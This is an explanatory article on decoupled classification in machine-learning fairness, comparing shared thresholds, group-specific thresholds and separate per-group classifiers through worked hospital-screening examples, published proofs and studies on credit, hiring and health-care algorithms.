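# Decoupled classification: separate thresholds and classifiers for each group

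## Scores, thresholds and patient groups

Decoupled classification is an approach to fairness in machine learning in which the rule for deciding about a person depends on that person's group. A hospital that screens for an illness might refer women for a test at a lower estimated risk than men, or it might train one model on women's records and another on men's. Many of the better-known fairness methods instead keep sex or ethnicity out of the model, or adjust the model until it makes errors at the same rate in every group. Supporters of decoupling, who argue for it mainly in medicine, object that these methods can reduce accuracy, sometimes for the group they are meant to protect. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) set out the approach under that name in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. They warned that group-dependent rules could be used to discriminate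 on purpose, and that some jurisdictions forbid such rules for tasks such as hiring.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier sorts people into two classes, those who get a positive decision and those who do not. In medicine, the positive decision is usually a test or a treatment. Most classifiers work in two steps. First, a model uses facts from a patient's record, such as blood pressure or a laboratory result, to calculate a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the patient has the illness. Then the classifier compares the score with a threshold and gives a positive decision to patients who score at or above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a patient who scores 0.6 gets the test and a patient who scores 0.3 does not.

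The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed illness does harm m and a needless test does harm n. For a patient with probability r of being ill, the expected harm is r × m without the test and (1 − r) × n with it, so testing is better once r exceeds n / (m + n). If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 1/2, the value *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) adopts for that reason. If missing the illness is nine times as bad as a needless test, it is 1/10. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the same logic to derive a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. Any threshold, even a round number, reflects a judgement about how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive, a point *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes about decision-makers in general.

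All this works only if the score matches the real probability. This property is called calibration, and it means that among people with score s, a share s has the outcome. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) applies the definition to groups by requiring this to hold at every score within every group, so that 0.6 means a 60% risk for both men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a looser definition, which requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. They point out that this definition allows a score equal to one minus the true risk, which ranks everybody backwards.

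Even the strict version is a weak requirement. A model that gave every patient their group's average risk would meet it but be useless for deciding whom to test.

### Two groups at the same threshold

This example uses invented numbers for two groups, A and B, of 1,000 patients each. The model gives only four different scores and is calibrated in both groups, so the number of ill patients at each score is the score times the number of patients who have it. For example, 300 patients with a score of 0.6 include 180 who are ill.

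| Score | A: patients | A: ill | A: not ill | B: patients | B: ill | B: not ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | 470 | 1,000 | 290 | 710 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 53% in A and 29% in B. If the threshold is 0.5 for everyone, the patients who score 0.6 or 0.9 get the test, 600 people in A and 200 in B. Two rates describe how the rule serves each group. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who get the positive decision, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get that decision.

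| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | (180 + 270) / 530 = 84.9% | (60 + 90) / 290 = 51.7% |
| False positive rate | (120 + 30) / 470 = 31.9% | (40 + 10) / 710 = 7.0% |

The rule finds more than four in five of the ill patients in A and barely half of those in B. It also sends almost a third of the healthy patients in A for an unnecessary test, compared with one in fourteen in B. These differences occur even though the score means the same thing in both groups and the cut-off is the same for every patient.

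The gap arises because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. Half of group B, 500 patients, score 0.1, and one in ten of them is ill. Those 50 ill patients and another 90 who score 0.3 make up 140 of B's 290 ill patients, and all of them fall below the threshold. In group A, only 80 of the 530 ill patients have these two low scores. A has more false positives because many of its patients score 0.6, and four in ten of those are healthy.

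Different base rates make such differences in error rates almost unavoidable, but they are not the only cause. If every patient in another group of 1,000 scored 0.53 and 53% of them were ill, the scores would be calibrated and the base rate would be the same as A's. At a threshold of 0.5 everyone would get the test, so sensitivity and the false positive rate would both be 100%. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the average of a group's calibrated scores must equal its base rate, while the spread around that average depends on how well the available measurements separate the ill from the healthy in that group. Both the average and the spread affect the error rates. A perfect model avoids these differences because it gives only scores of 0 and 1 and makes no errors in any group, whatever the base rates.

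Unequal error rates alone therefore do not show that a model works less well for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of the risk of rearrest for a violent offence among defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rearrest rate was 21% among Black defendants and 12% among white defendants, and at a shared threshold the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. But the model distinguished defendants who were rearrested from those who were not about equally well in both groups. The usual measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, which was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. A harsher threshold for one group could have produced a similar gap in false positives, so we cannot infer the cause from the gap alone.

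None of that helps the 140 ill patients in B who go home untested. A common response is to impose a parity constraint, which requires some rate to be equal across groups. One such constraint requires equal shares of positive decisions, which in the example are 60% in A and 20% in B. Another requires equal sensitivity, and a stricter one requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, sort most such criteria into three families. The constraints above cover two of them, and the third compares how often decisions were right. The example meets that criterion, because 75% of the patients who get the test are ill in each group (450 of 600 in A and 150 of 200 in B).

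That last equality holds here because, in both groups, half of the tested patients happen to score 0.6 and half 0.9. Calibrated scores do not guarantee it once a threshold turns them into yes-or-no decisions. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that for some calibrated scores, only a narrow set of group-blind threshold rules achieves it.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a group-blind rule, which does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. The sensitive attribute is the recorded trait that defines the groups, such as sex, ethnicity or age band. Two patients who differ only in that trait get the same decision. Designers often build such a rule from a pooled classifier, a single classifier trained on everyone's data without the sensitive attribute.

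Removing the group attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee that its predictions will differ less between groups. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) tested this on a standard set of 1994 US census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the data, women reach that income at 0.36 times the rate of men. Removing gender from the inputs left both the models' accuracy and the gap between their predictions for men and women almost unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the other variables carrying much the same information as gender.

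Leaving the attribute out can also make scores poorly calibrated. In Broward County, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that ignores gender, reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that diabetes risk estimates that leave out race are too low for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and too high for white patients. According to the article, there may be good reasons to leave race out, such as guarding against the idea that race is biological destiny, but doing so leads to poorer treatment for patients in every group.

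A rule with a shared threshold can still use group membership. A model can take sex as an input and produce scores that are calibrated for men and for women, and the same threshold can then be applied to everyone. In the example with A and B, the model may well have needed group membership as an input to be calibrated in both.

The next design keeps one score but gives each group its own threshold. Patients get the test if their score reaches their group's threshold. Moving group B's threshold changes how many of B's patients get the test but not how they are ranked, so a patient with a score of 0.3 never ranks above one from the same group with 0.6. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) observes that, when group membership is known, many methods for adjusting a finished model's scores are equivalent to choosing separate thresholds, because they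 stretch or shift the scores within each group without reordering anyone.

Decoupled classifiers go further than separate thresholds because each group gets its own classifier, applied only to its members. In the notation of Dwork and colleagues, a person x who belongs to group g(x) gets the decision c<sub>g(x)</sub>(x), where c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on are the classifiers for the separate groups. Because each classifier learns its own weights, a laboratory value that signals danger in men can count for little in women, and the order of patients within a group can change. The drawback is that a small group's classifier has only that group's records to learn from, unless the designer also uses other groups' records. *An Empirical Comparison* describes a range of compromises, such as giving the other groups' records less weight in training. At the far end of that range, the designer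 trains many candidate models on everybody and only picks the best performer for each group.

In an experiment on census data by Besse and colleagues, separate models for men and women narrowed the gap in positive predictions but did not close it. A single model with a lower threshold for women allowed them to set the ratio of women's to men's positive predictions at 0.8, a level regulators have used as a rule of thumb, but clearly increased false positives among women. Overall accuracy reflected little of that increase because the data contain fewer women than men.

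The field's terminology does not distinguish these designs. Strictly, "decoupled" refers only to separate classifiers. Dwork and colleagues define it this way, and Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) follow them in *Fairness without Harm*, training a classifier for each group on that group's data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) also assigns a classifier to each group, but its method works without access to sensitive attributes.

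*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), a theoretical paper on how people respond to selection rules, uses "decoupling" for any case in which an institution assesses groups by different rules. In its simplest model, each person has one score, and a rule is just a threshold on that score.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "decoupled classifiers" in a particularly confusing way in *Fairness Theatre*. They studied a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will fail to finish their programmes. Their "decoupled classifiers" are small regressions, one per group, each fitted to the scores of an existing model. A regression with a single score as its input normally just rescales that score, so fitting one per group in effect sets a separate threshold for each group. The underlying system was itself decoupled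 in the strict sense, with separate models for domestic and international students, each trained on its own population, but the paper does not use the word for this.

Results about setting separate thresholds on one calibrated score do not carry over to separately trained models, which may be badly calibrated in a small group. Changing only the thresholds also does not provide the gains from learning separate weights for each group. Below, "decoupled classifiers" has its strict meaning.

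### Why the setting is usually medicine

Ustun and colleagues accept that equal treatment across groups is the right aim in hiring or sentencing, where a rule that depends on sex or ethnicity may be wrongful discrimination. They hold that medicine is different because doctors have a duty to do the best for each patient and to harm none, which makes accuracy for the patient the natural standard. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) take a similar view in their survey, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*. They write that algorithms for predicting disease should probably use at least some sensitive attributes, and that developers should seek the best performance for each group instead of accepting equally bad performance for all.

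The survey does not extend this to allocating healthcare resources, where an algorithm probably should not rely on gender, ethnicity or social status. The distinction makes sense because a more accurate diagnosis for one patient usually takes nothing away from another, whereas giving one patient a place on a programme with limited capacity does. The college in *Fairness Theatre* also has a limited resource to allocate, since every student its system flags by mistake takes up time that an adviser could have spent on someone else.

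Group-dependent rules are also more practical in medicine because they require knowing a person's group, and medical records often contain a patient's age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, this information may be missing or off limits. At the Ontario college, only 47% of students had a record of whether they were the first in their family to attend, too few for McConvey and colleagues to compare the groups. Medicine has a milder form of this problem because, as Petersen and colleagues note, some patients do not identify with any of the available categories.

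## A different threshold for each group

In the example, nearly half of the ill patients in group B go home untested. The simplest remedy is to keep the model and change the cut-offs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose a cut-off for each group so that the groups' error rates match.

Hardt and colleagues' method works on a finished score, whatever model produced it. It needs a sample of people whose score, group and outcome are known. For each group, the designer calculates the sensitivity and the false positive rate at every possible threshold. To equalise sensitivity, the designer picks a target, finds the threshold at which each group reaches it, and adds up the loss from the resulting errors. The designer repeats this for other targets to find the one with the lowest total loss. Hardt and colleagues call equal sensitivity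 "equal opportunity". In their main example the outcome is repaying a loan, so among people who would repay, every group has the same chance of getting a loan.

Matching the false positive rate as well is harder. A single threshold sets both of a group's rates, and two groups may have no pair of thresholds at which both rates agree. Suppose the hospital lowers B's threshold to 0.3. B then has a sensitivity of 82.8% and a false positive rate of 36.6%. At a threshold of 0.5, A does better on both, with 84.9% and 31.9%, and no threshold gives A the same pair of rates as B. The hospital could match B's rates by making some of A's decisions at random, such as ignoring the score for a random 13% of A's patients and testing a random 68% of those. Hardt and colleagues instead randomize between two thresholds, so that people above both always get the positive decision and people between them get it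 with a fixed probability. Either way, the hospital deliberately makes worse decisions for A, because matching both rates means that no group can have better error rates than the group the score predicts worst.

Hardt and colleagues tried these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. Their imaginary lender makes money on a borrower whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%. With no fairness requirement, the most profitable rule already sets thresholds by race, because the same score went with different default rates in different groups. The other rules earned these shares of the maximum profit:

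| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 99.3% |
| Equal sensitivity | 92.8% |
| Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal shares of positive decisions | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify under a single threshold than white or Asian applicants. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender pay to close that gap, because a lender that loses money when its score predicts poorly for a small group has a reason to collect better data on that group. If the lender were free to maximise profit, it could turn the group's members away instead.

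### The example worked both ways

The hospital can bring the two groups' sensitivities together by lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 or by raising A's from 0.5 to 0.9.

| | 0.5 for both | B lowered to 0.3 | A raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in A | 84.9% | 84.9% | 50.9% |
| Sensitivity in B | 51.7% | 82.8% | 51.7% |
| Ill patients missed | 220 | 130 | 400 |
| Healthy patients tested | 200 | 410 | 80 |
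| Total errors | 420 | 540 | 480 |

Lowering B's threshold finds 90 more ill patients in B and sends 210 more healthy people for a test. Raising A's threshold changes no decisions in B. It misses 180 ill patients in A whom the original rule would have found, and it spares 120 healthy people a test. It still produces fewer total errors than lowering B's threshold, 480 rather than 540.

The sensitivities match only roughly because the model gives just four different scores. A lottery can close the remaining gap. With B's threshold at 0.3, for instance, the hospital could also test about one in eight of the B patients who score 0.1, chosen at random.

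A designer who asks a computer for the most accurate rule with equal sensitivity will therefore get something close to the rule that misses 400 people. The exact optimum sets A's threshold at 0.9, also tests about seven A patients with a score of 0.6, and makes about 479 errors. Accuracy counts a missed illness and a needless test as equally bad. Lowering B's threshold instead of raising A's finds 270 more ill patients but tests 330 more healthy ones, so it does less harm if a missed illness is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless test, and in most screening programmes it is far worse than that.

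### Why no other rule is more accurate

Hardt and colleagues proved part of the general result. If the score is the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, including their group, then the best rule under a parity constraint needs only the score and the group. This is because any rule that uses more information can be replaced by one that uses only those two. The replacement gives each person the decision the old rule would have made for another person, drawn at random from those with the same score in the same group. It has the same error rates in every group as the old rule.

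Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that the best rule should set a separate threshold on the score for each group. They wrote about judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial, but the argument is the same for a hospital choosing whom to test.

If a patient is ill with probability p, testing them is correct with probability p, and not testing them is correct with probability 1 − p. Testing therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Across a group, the change is twice the sum of the tested patients' probabilities, minus the number of patients tested.

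If the share of the group that gets the test is fixed, the hospital can raise accuracy only by increasing the sum of the tested patients' probabilities. That sum is largest when the hospital tests the patients with the highest scores, which is what a threshold does. With a threshold of 0.5, the hospital tests 200 patients in group B and finds 150 who are ill. If it moved ten of those tests from patients with a score of 0.6 to patients with a score of 0.3, it would expect to find three fewer ill patients and test three more healthy ones.

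Suppose the constraint requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. If a rule meets it, replacing the people selected in each group with the same number of top scorers from that group leaves the shares unchanged, and accuracy can only rise. The best rule therefore applies a threshold within each group. Because the groups' scores are distributed differently, the same share usually corresponds to a different threshold in each.

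Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, extended the argument to looser constraints, such as a cap on the gap between the groups' shares or a minimum ratio between them. These constraints also depend only on the shares, so the same proof applies. By the same reasoning, any group-blind rule that selects the same share of each group as the best pair of thresholds can be no more accurate than those thresholds, and it matches their accuracy only if it makes the same decisions.

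The argument for equal error rates needs one more step, because swapping one patient for another changes the rates. Suppose a rule tests 40 patients in B with a score of 0.3 while leaving at least 70 with a score of 0.6 untested. Of the 40, 12 are ill and 28 are healthy. If the hospital instead tests 70 of the higher-scoring patients, 42 are ill and 28 are healthy. The false positive rate stays the same, and the hospital finds 30 more ill patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that such an exchange is possible whenever a rule selects a lower-scoring person over a higher-scoring one in the same group. A similar exchange works for equal sensitivity. The hospital can replace the original 40 patients with 20 who have a score of 0.6, of whom 12 are also ill but only 8 are healthy.

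Corbett-Davies and colleagues also show that thresholds remain best when the false positive rates only have to agree within a set margin, and when the number of places is fixed. Their proof assumes that scores are spread continuously from 0 to 1. When many people share one score, as in the example, the best rule may require drawing lots among them. The result also takes the parity constraint as given. Without one, the most accurate rule is a single threshold for everyone, and the result does not establish whether parity is worth departing from that rule.

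### How far each threshold moves

Later work has derived explicit formulas for this result and widened its scope. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the optimal rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. Their version covers limits of any chosen size on the gap between groups in positive decisions, sensitivity and false positive rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (November 2026) presents the form of the optimal classifier as well known.

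For equal shares of positive decisions the formula is short. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, state it in log-odds. In terms of probabilities, the two thresholds are

1/2 + t / (2π<sub>1</sub>) and 1/2 − t / (2π<sub>0</sub>),

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>0</sub> are the two groups' shares of the population. The number t is the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within the permitted limit, and when it is zero both thresholds are 0.5. In the example each group is half the population, and t comes out at 0.2. A's threshold becomes 0.7 and B's becomes 0.3, with a lottery that picks 100 of the 300 B patients who score exactly 0.3. The hospital then tests 30% of each group and makes 520 errors.

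The smaller group's threshold moves further, because changing the share of that group selected by one percentage point alters fewer decisions. If the group is a tenth of the population, its threshold moves nine times as far as the other group's.

The first steps towards parity reduce accuracy the least. Changing the decision for someone with a score of 0.48 loses only 0.04 correct decisions on average, while changing it for someone with a score of 0.3 loses 0.4. The best rule therefore starts with the people whose scores are closest to 0.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for all the gaps they study, each further reduction of the same size in the permitted gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

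This gives designers a reason to consider partial parity, but they must then decide how large a gap to allow. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, imagine one group of defendants who each have a 51% chance of reoffending and another group who each have a 49% chance. A threshold of 50% gives the groups false positive rates of 100% and 0%. Menghani and colleagues think such a small difference in risk cannot justify such a large difference in treatment, although a difference between 99% and 1% could. They would let the gap in false positive rates grow in proportion to the gap in base rates, with the proportion set by how bad each kind of error is and how bad the imbalance itself is. Separate thresholds work poorly in the 51% and 49% example because everyone in a group has the same score. Without a lottery, the court can equalize the rates only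 by labeling all the defendants high-risk or none of them.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives the optimal rule for decisions with more than two possible classes. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that group-specific thresholds are optimal for a very broad set of fairness measures and decision-maker goals. Its theorem can hold even when the group is not an input, provided the other inputs reveal it.

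All these proofs assume that the score is the true probability, which a trained model only approximates. Hardt and colleagues showed that the adjusted rule is still close to the best possible one if the distribution of scores within each group is close to that of the true probabilities. But changing the thresholds does not improve a poor score. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a 2017 analysis by Woodworth and others, which found that adjusting a finished model cannot always reach the best accuracy when both error rates must match. Methods that build the constraint into training can do better, but they usually need retraining whenever the permitted gap changes. As a compromise, Sakata and Fukuchi propose training the model so that later threshold changes reduce its accuracy less. In their experiments, this method consistently beat ordinary threshold adjustment and was competitive with methods that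 retrain.

### Using the attribute only in training

Many designers want parity from a group-blind rule, one that does not use a person's sex or ethnicity. They use these attributes only to train the model, typically by penalising scores that correlate with them. Lipton and colleagues call such methods "disparate learning processes" and raise three objections: the rule can treat groups differently in a hidden way, it can harm members of the group it is meant to help, and it loses accuracy.

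When the other inputs completely reveal the sensitive attribute, a flexible enough model can reconstruct each person's group and apply any group-specific thresholds, while formally remaining group-blind. Lipton and colleagues use "treatment disparity" as a technical term for a rule's use of the sensitive attribute as an input. They argue that a rule that reconstructs the attribute from other inputs should be considered no less suspect than one that uses it directly, though how courts would treat either is a legal question. They also warn that designers have an incentive to add inputs that predict a person's group, even if those inputs have nothing to do with the outcome, because doing so can improve the model's results.

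More often, the other inputs only partly reveal the group, and members of the protected group can then lose out. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. Women had about 5 years of experience on average and men about 11, so employers had hired men much more often. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then trained a group-blind model to equalise hiring rates, using a method published by Zafar and others.

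The hiring rates were almost equal, but the model made them so by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old process would have hired, and it accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. With a separate threshold for each sex, an employer could have hired the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

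Nobody would knowingly put hair length into a hiring model, but the same mechanism applies to other features. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) derives the best rule for cases where the attribute is unavailable. Under this rule, each person's threshold depends on their estimated probability of belonging to each group, so a woman whose record resembles a typical man's gets a threshold close to the men's. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) reports that later theoretical work confirmed Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that optimal group-blind rules can use irrelevant features and disrupt the ranking within a group.

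The same thing happened with real applicants. Lipton and colleagues used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Men and women were admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining inputs, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Training for parity still changed the decision for 43 applicants in the test data from admission to rejection, including five women whose records looked more like those of male applicants.

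The gain in accuracy from using separate thresholds was small in this case. An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The group-blind method raised this to 77.6%, the most it could achieve, and group-specific thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy. The greater advantage of group-specific thresholds was that they could bring the ratio to about 100% while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

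The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. They set the group thresholds so that accuracy matched that of the group-blind method. Each ratio below is the share of positive predictions in the protected group divided by the share in the other group.

| Prediction task | Ratio: ordinary model | Ratio: attribute in training only | Ratio: group thresholds | Accuracy: ordinary model | Accuracy: attribute in training only |
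|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Employee leaving | 65% | 69% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Customer leaving | 49% | 84% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Group thresholds came much closer to parity on four of the five datasets, and on the marketing data both methods essentially reached it. The credit card comparison favors the thresholds, because they were allowed to lose as much accuracy as the group-blind method, which lost eight percentage points there. The experiments cover only one group-blind method, which relies on an approximation. The case against group-blind methods in general depends on the proof, and the experiments show that the loss can be large in practice.

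Group thresholds have other practical advantages. The score still estimates risk, whereas training for parity distorts it. A policymaker can see how a threshold of 0.4 for one group and 0.5 for another affects people, but the effects of a penalty used in training are harder to see. A designer can also require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision they would otherwise have had. However, Lipton and colleagues concede that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make it hard to estimate the probabilities that good thresholds depend on.

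### When equal predictive value reverses the ranking

Under the constraints discussed so far, a higher score never hurts a person's chances within their group. It can when the constraint is on predictive value, the share of people with a positive decision who turn out to have the outcome. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that the best rule still uses a threshold for each group, but that in one group it may select the people below the threshold and reject those above it.

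Suppose every group must have a predictive value of v. This fixes the average gain per person selected, so if that gain is positive, the decision-maker wants to select as many people as possible. If v is above a group's base rate, selecting everyone would make the group's predictive value too low, and the decision-maker can exclude the fewest people by dropping the lowest scorers. If v is below the base rate, selecting everyone would make the predictive value too high, and dropping the highest scorers excludes the fewest people.

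The hospital could run into this problem if it lowers B's threshold to 0.3. It would then test 500 patients in B, of whom 240 are ill, a predictive value of 48%. In A, 53% of patients are ill, so even testing everyone gives a predictive value above 48%, and any ordinary threshold raises it further. To match 48% while testing as many people as possible, the hospital would test every A patient who scores 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 and leave out about 119 of the 300 who score 0.9. This rule satisfies the constraint, but no clinician could defend leaving out patients who have a 90% chance of being ill.

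The hospital can easily avoid the perverse rule, because a threshold of 0.5 for both groups gives each a predictive value of 75%. But Baumann and colleagues show that a decision-maker may prefer it. They simulated a bank that gains 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. When the two groups were the same size, the best rule used ordinary thresholds, with a higher one for the group with the lower base rate. When they made the higher-rate group a tenth the size of the other, changing the larger group's threshold became too expensive. The bank then did best with a predictive value of 0.56 for both groups. This was below the smaller group's base rate, so the bank refused loans to that group's most reliable borrowers. *Fairness vs Performance* confirms that refusing the most reliable candidates can be optimal in its more general setting.

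Some definitions also require that, among people with a negative decision, the share who have the outcome be the same in every group. Baumann and colleagues proved that the best rule then follows the ranking in only one group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, solved the problem for scores that take a limited number of values, like those in the example. Their solution typically requires random decisions in at least one group.

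Benger and Ligett applied it to credit scores for white and Black Americans. Before the adjustment, 91% of accepted white applicants and 79% of accepted Black applicants repaid. Among those rejected, 20% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants would have repaid. Afterwards, 91% of accepted applicants in each group repaid, but the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid rose to 23% in both. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. It fell less, from 81.9% to 81.7%, when Benger and Ligett predicted the incomes of men and women in California. The requirement gets harder to meet with more groups, and there may be no pair of values that all of them can share.

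## The case for one threshold, and what equal error rates cost

Separate thresholds are the most accurate way to meet a parity constraint, but many researchers who study medical prediction think a hospital usually has no reason to adopt one. They think patients in every group do best when the hospital bases a single threshold on the harms of false positives and false negatives, applies it to everybody and accepts the resulting error rates.

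### Three premises and a formula

The argument has three premises:

1. The score is calibrated in every group, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk for any patient who has it.
2. A missed case does the same harm in every group, and so does a false alarm.
3. The hospital's aim is the greatest total benefit for patients.

With m as the harm of a missed case and c as the harm of a false alarm, the threshold that keeps expected harm lowest is, as before,

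c / (c + m).

This formula does not include the patient's group. If the premises hold, a different threshold for one group either withholds the test from patients it would help on balance or gives it to patients it would harm on balance.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) derives the same threshold from the value of each possible outcome. In this version, m is how much an ill patient gains from treatment, so it is small when the treatment works badly, and c is how much a healthy patient loses from unnecessary treatment.

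Suppose a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25, and the hospital should test patients who score 0.3. Of every 100 such patients, 30 are ill. Sending them all home does 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm, and testing them all does 70. The same holds for the 200 patients in group A and the 300 in group B with that score. When the hospital lowered only B's threshold to 0.3, it brought the two sensitivities close together, but it sent home 200 patients in A, 60 of them ill, who had the same risk as patients it tested in B.

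Researchers compare such rules by their net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of people assessed. If t is the threshold that the harms imply, the weight is t / (1 − t), which equals c / m. When t is 0.25, three needless tests offset the benefit of finding one ill patient. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves and cost curves, two ways of plotting a model's usefulness. A decision curve has the threshold on its horizontal axis and a cost curve has c / (c + m), so the two axes match for a calibrated score.

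| Thresholds | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients tested | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B | Net benefit overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 220 | 200 | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B | 130 | 410 | 0.400 | 0.153 | 0.277 |
| 0.9 in A, 0.5 in B | 400 | 80 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.197 |
| 0.25 for both | 70 | 550 | 0.413 | 0.153 | 0.283 |

The shared threshold of 0.25 does at least as well for each group as any other rule in the table, but its error rates differ between the groups. Sensitivity is 96.2% in A and 82.8% in B, and the false positive rate is 61.7% in A and 36.6% in B. Someone who accepts the premises will regard these gaps as a by-product of how risk is distributed within each group and see no reason to close them.

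### When the score is wrong

Calibration often fails for one group. Suppose the model underestimates risk in B, so that patients whose real risk is 30% get a score of only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, the hospital sends them home while testing patients in A who have the same risk. It can correct this by recalibrating the score for B, or by lowering B's threshold to the score that corresponds to a real risk of 25%. The lower threshold applies the same standard of real risk to both groups, and Pfohl and colleagues point out that it is still the best one, provided real risk rises steadily with the score.

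Recalibration is usually better than a new threshold, which corrects one decision but leaves the predicted risk wrong. Doctors may apply several thresholds to that prediction, and may also tell it to the patient. Neither method changes how the model ranks patients within a group, so if it ranks B's patients badly, the hospital needs better data or a better model.

Label bias is harder to detect. A model learns from recorded outcomes, called labels, and these may be less accurate for one group. Suppose doctors diagnose only two-thirds of the ill patients in B. If a patient in B has a 30% risk, a model trained on the diagnoses gives a score of 0.2. A calibration check won't reveal the error because it uses the same incomplete records.

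The best-documented case in health care is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but they trained the algorithm to predict spending on care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need. Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

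A lower threshold for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme, but it would have picked those with the highest expected bills, who are not always the sickest. The remedy is a score that predicts illness instead of bills. Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against a measure of illness that is equally reliable in every group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A group-specific threshold can fully correct label bias only if the hospital knows how many cases go unrecorded at each level of risk. In the example of the missing diagnoses, a threshold of about 0.17 for B would be exactly right, but a hospital seldom knows enough to work that out, because the missing cases are not in its data.

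### When the harms differ

Even when the score is correct, the reasoning behind a shared threshold can lead to separate ones. Suppose treatment prevents only half as much harm in B as in A. In B, a missed case is then 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.4. The hospital should treat patients with a score of 0.3 in A but not in B. Improving the score would not change this, because it already gives the correct risk.

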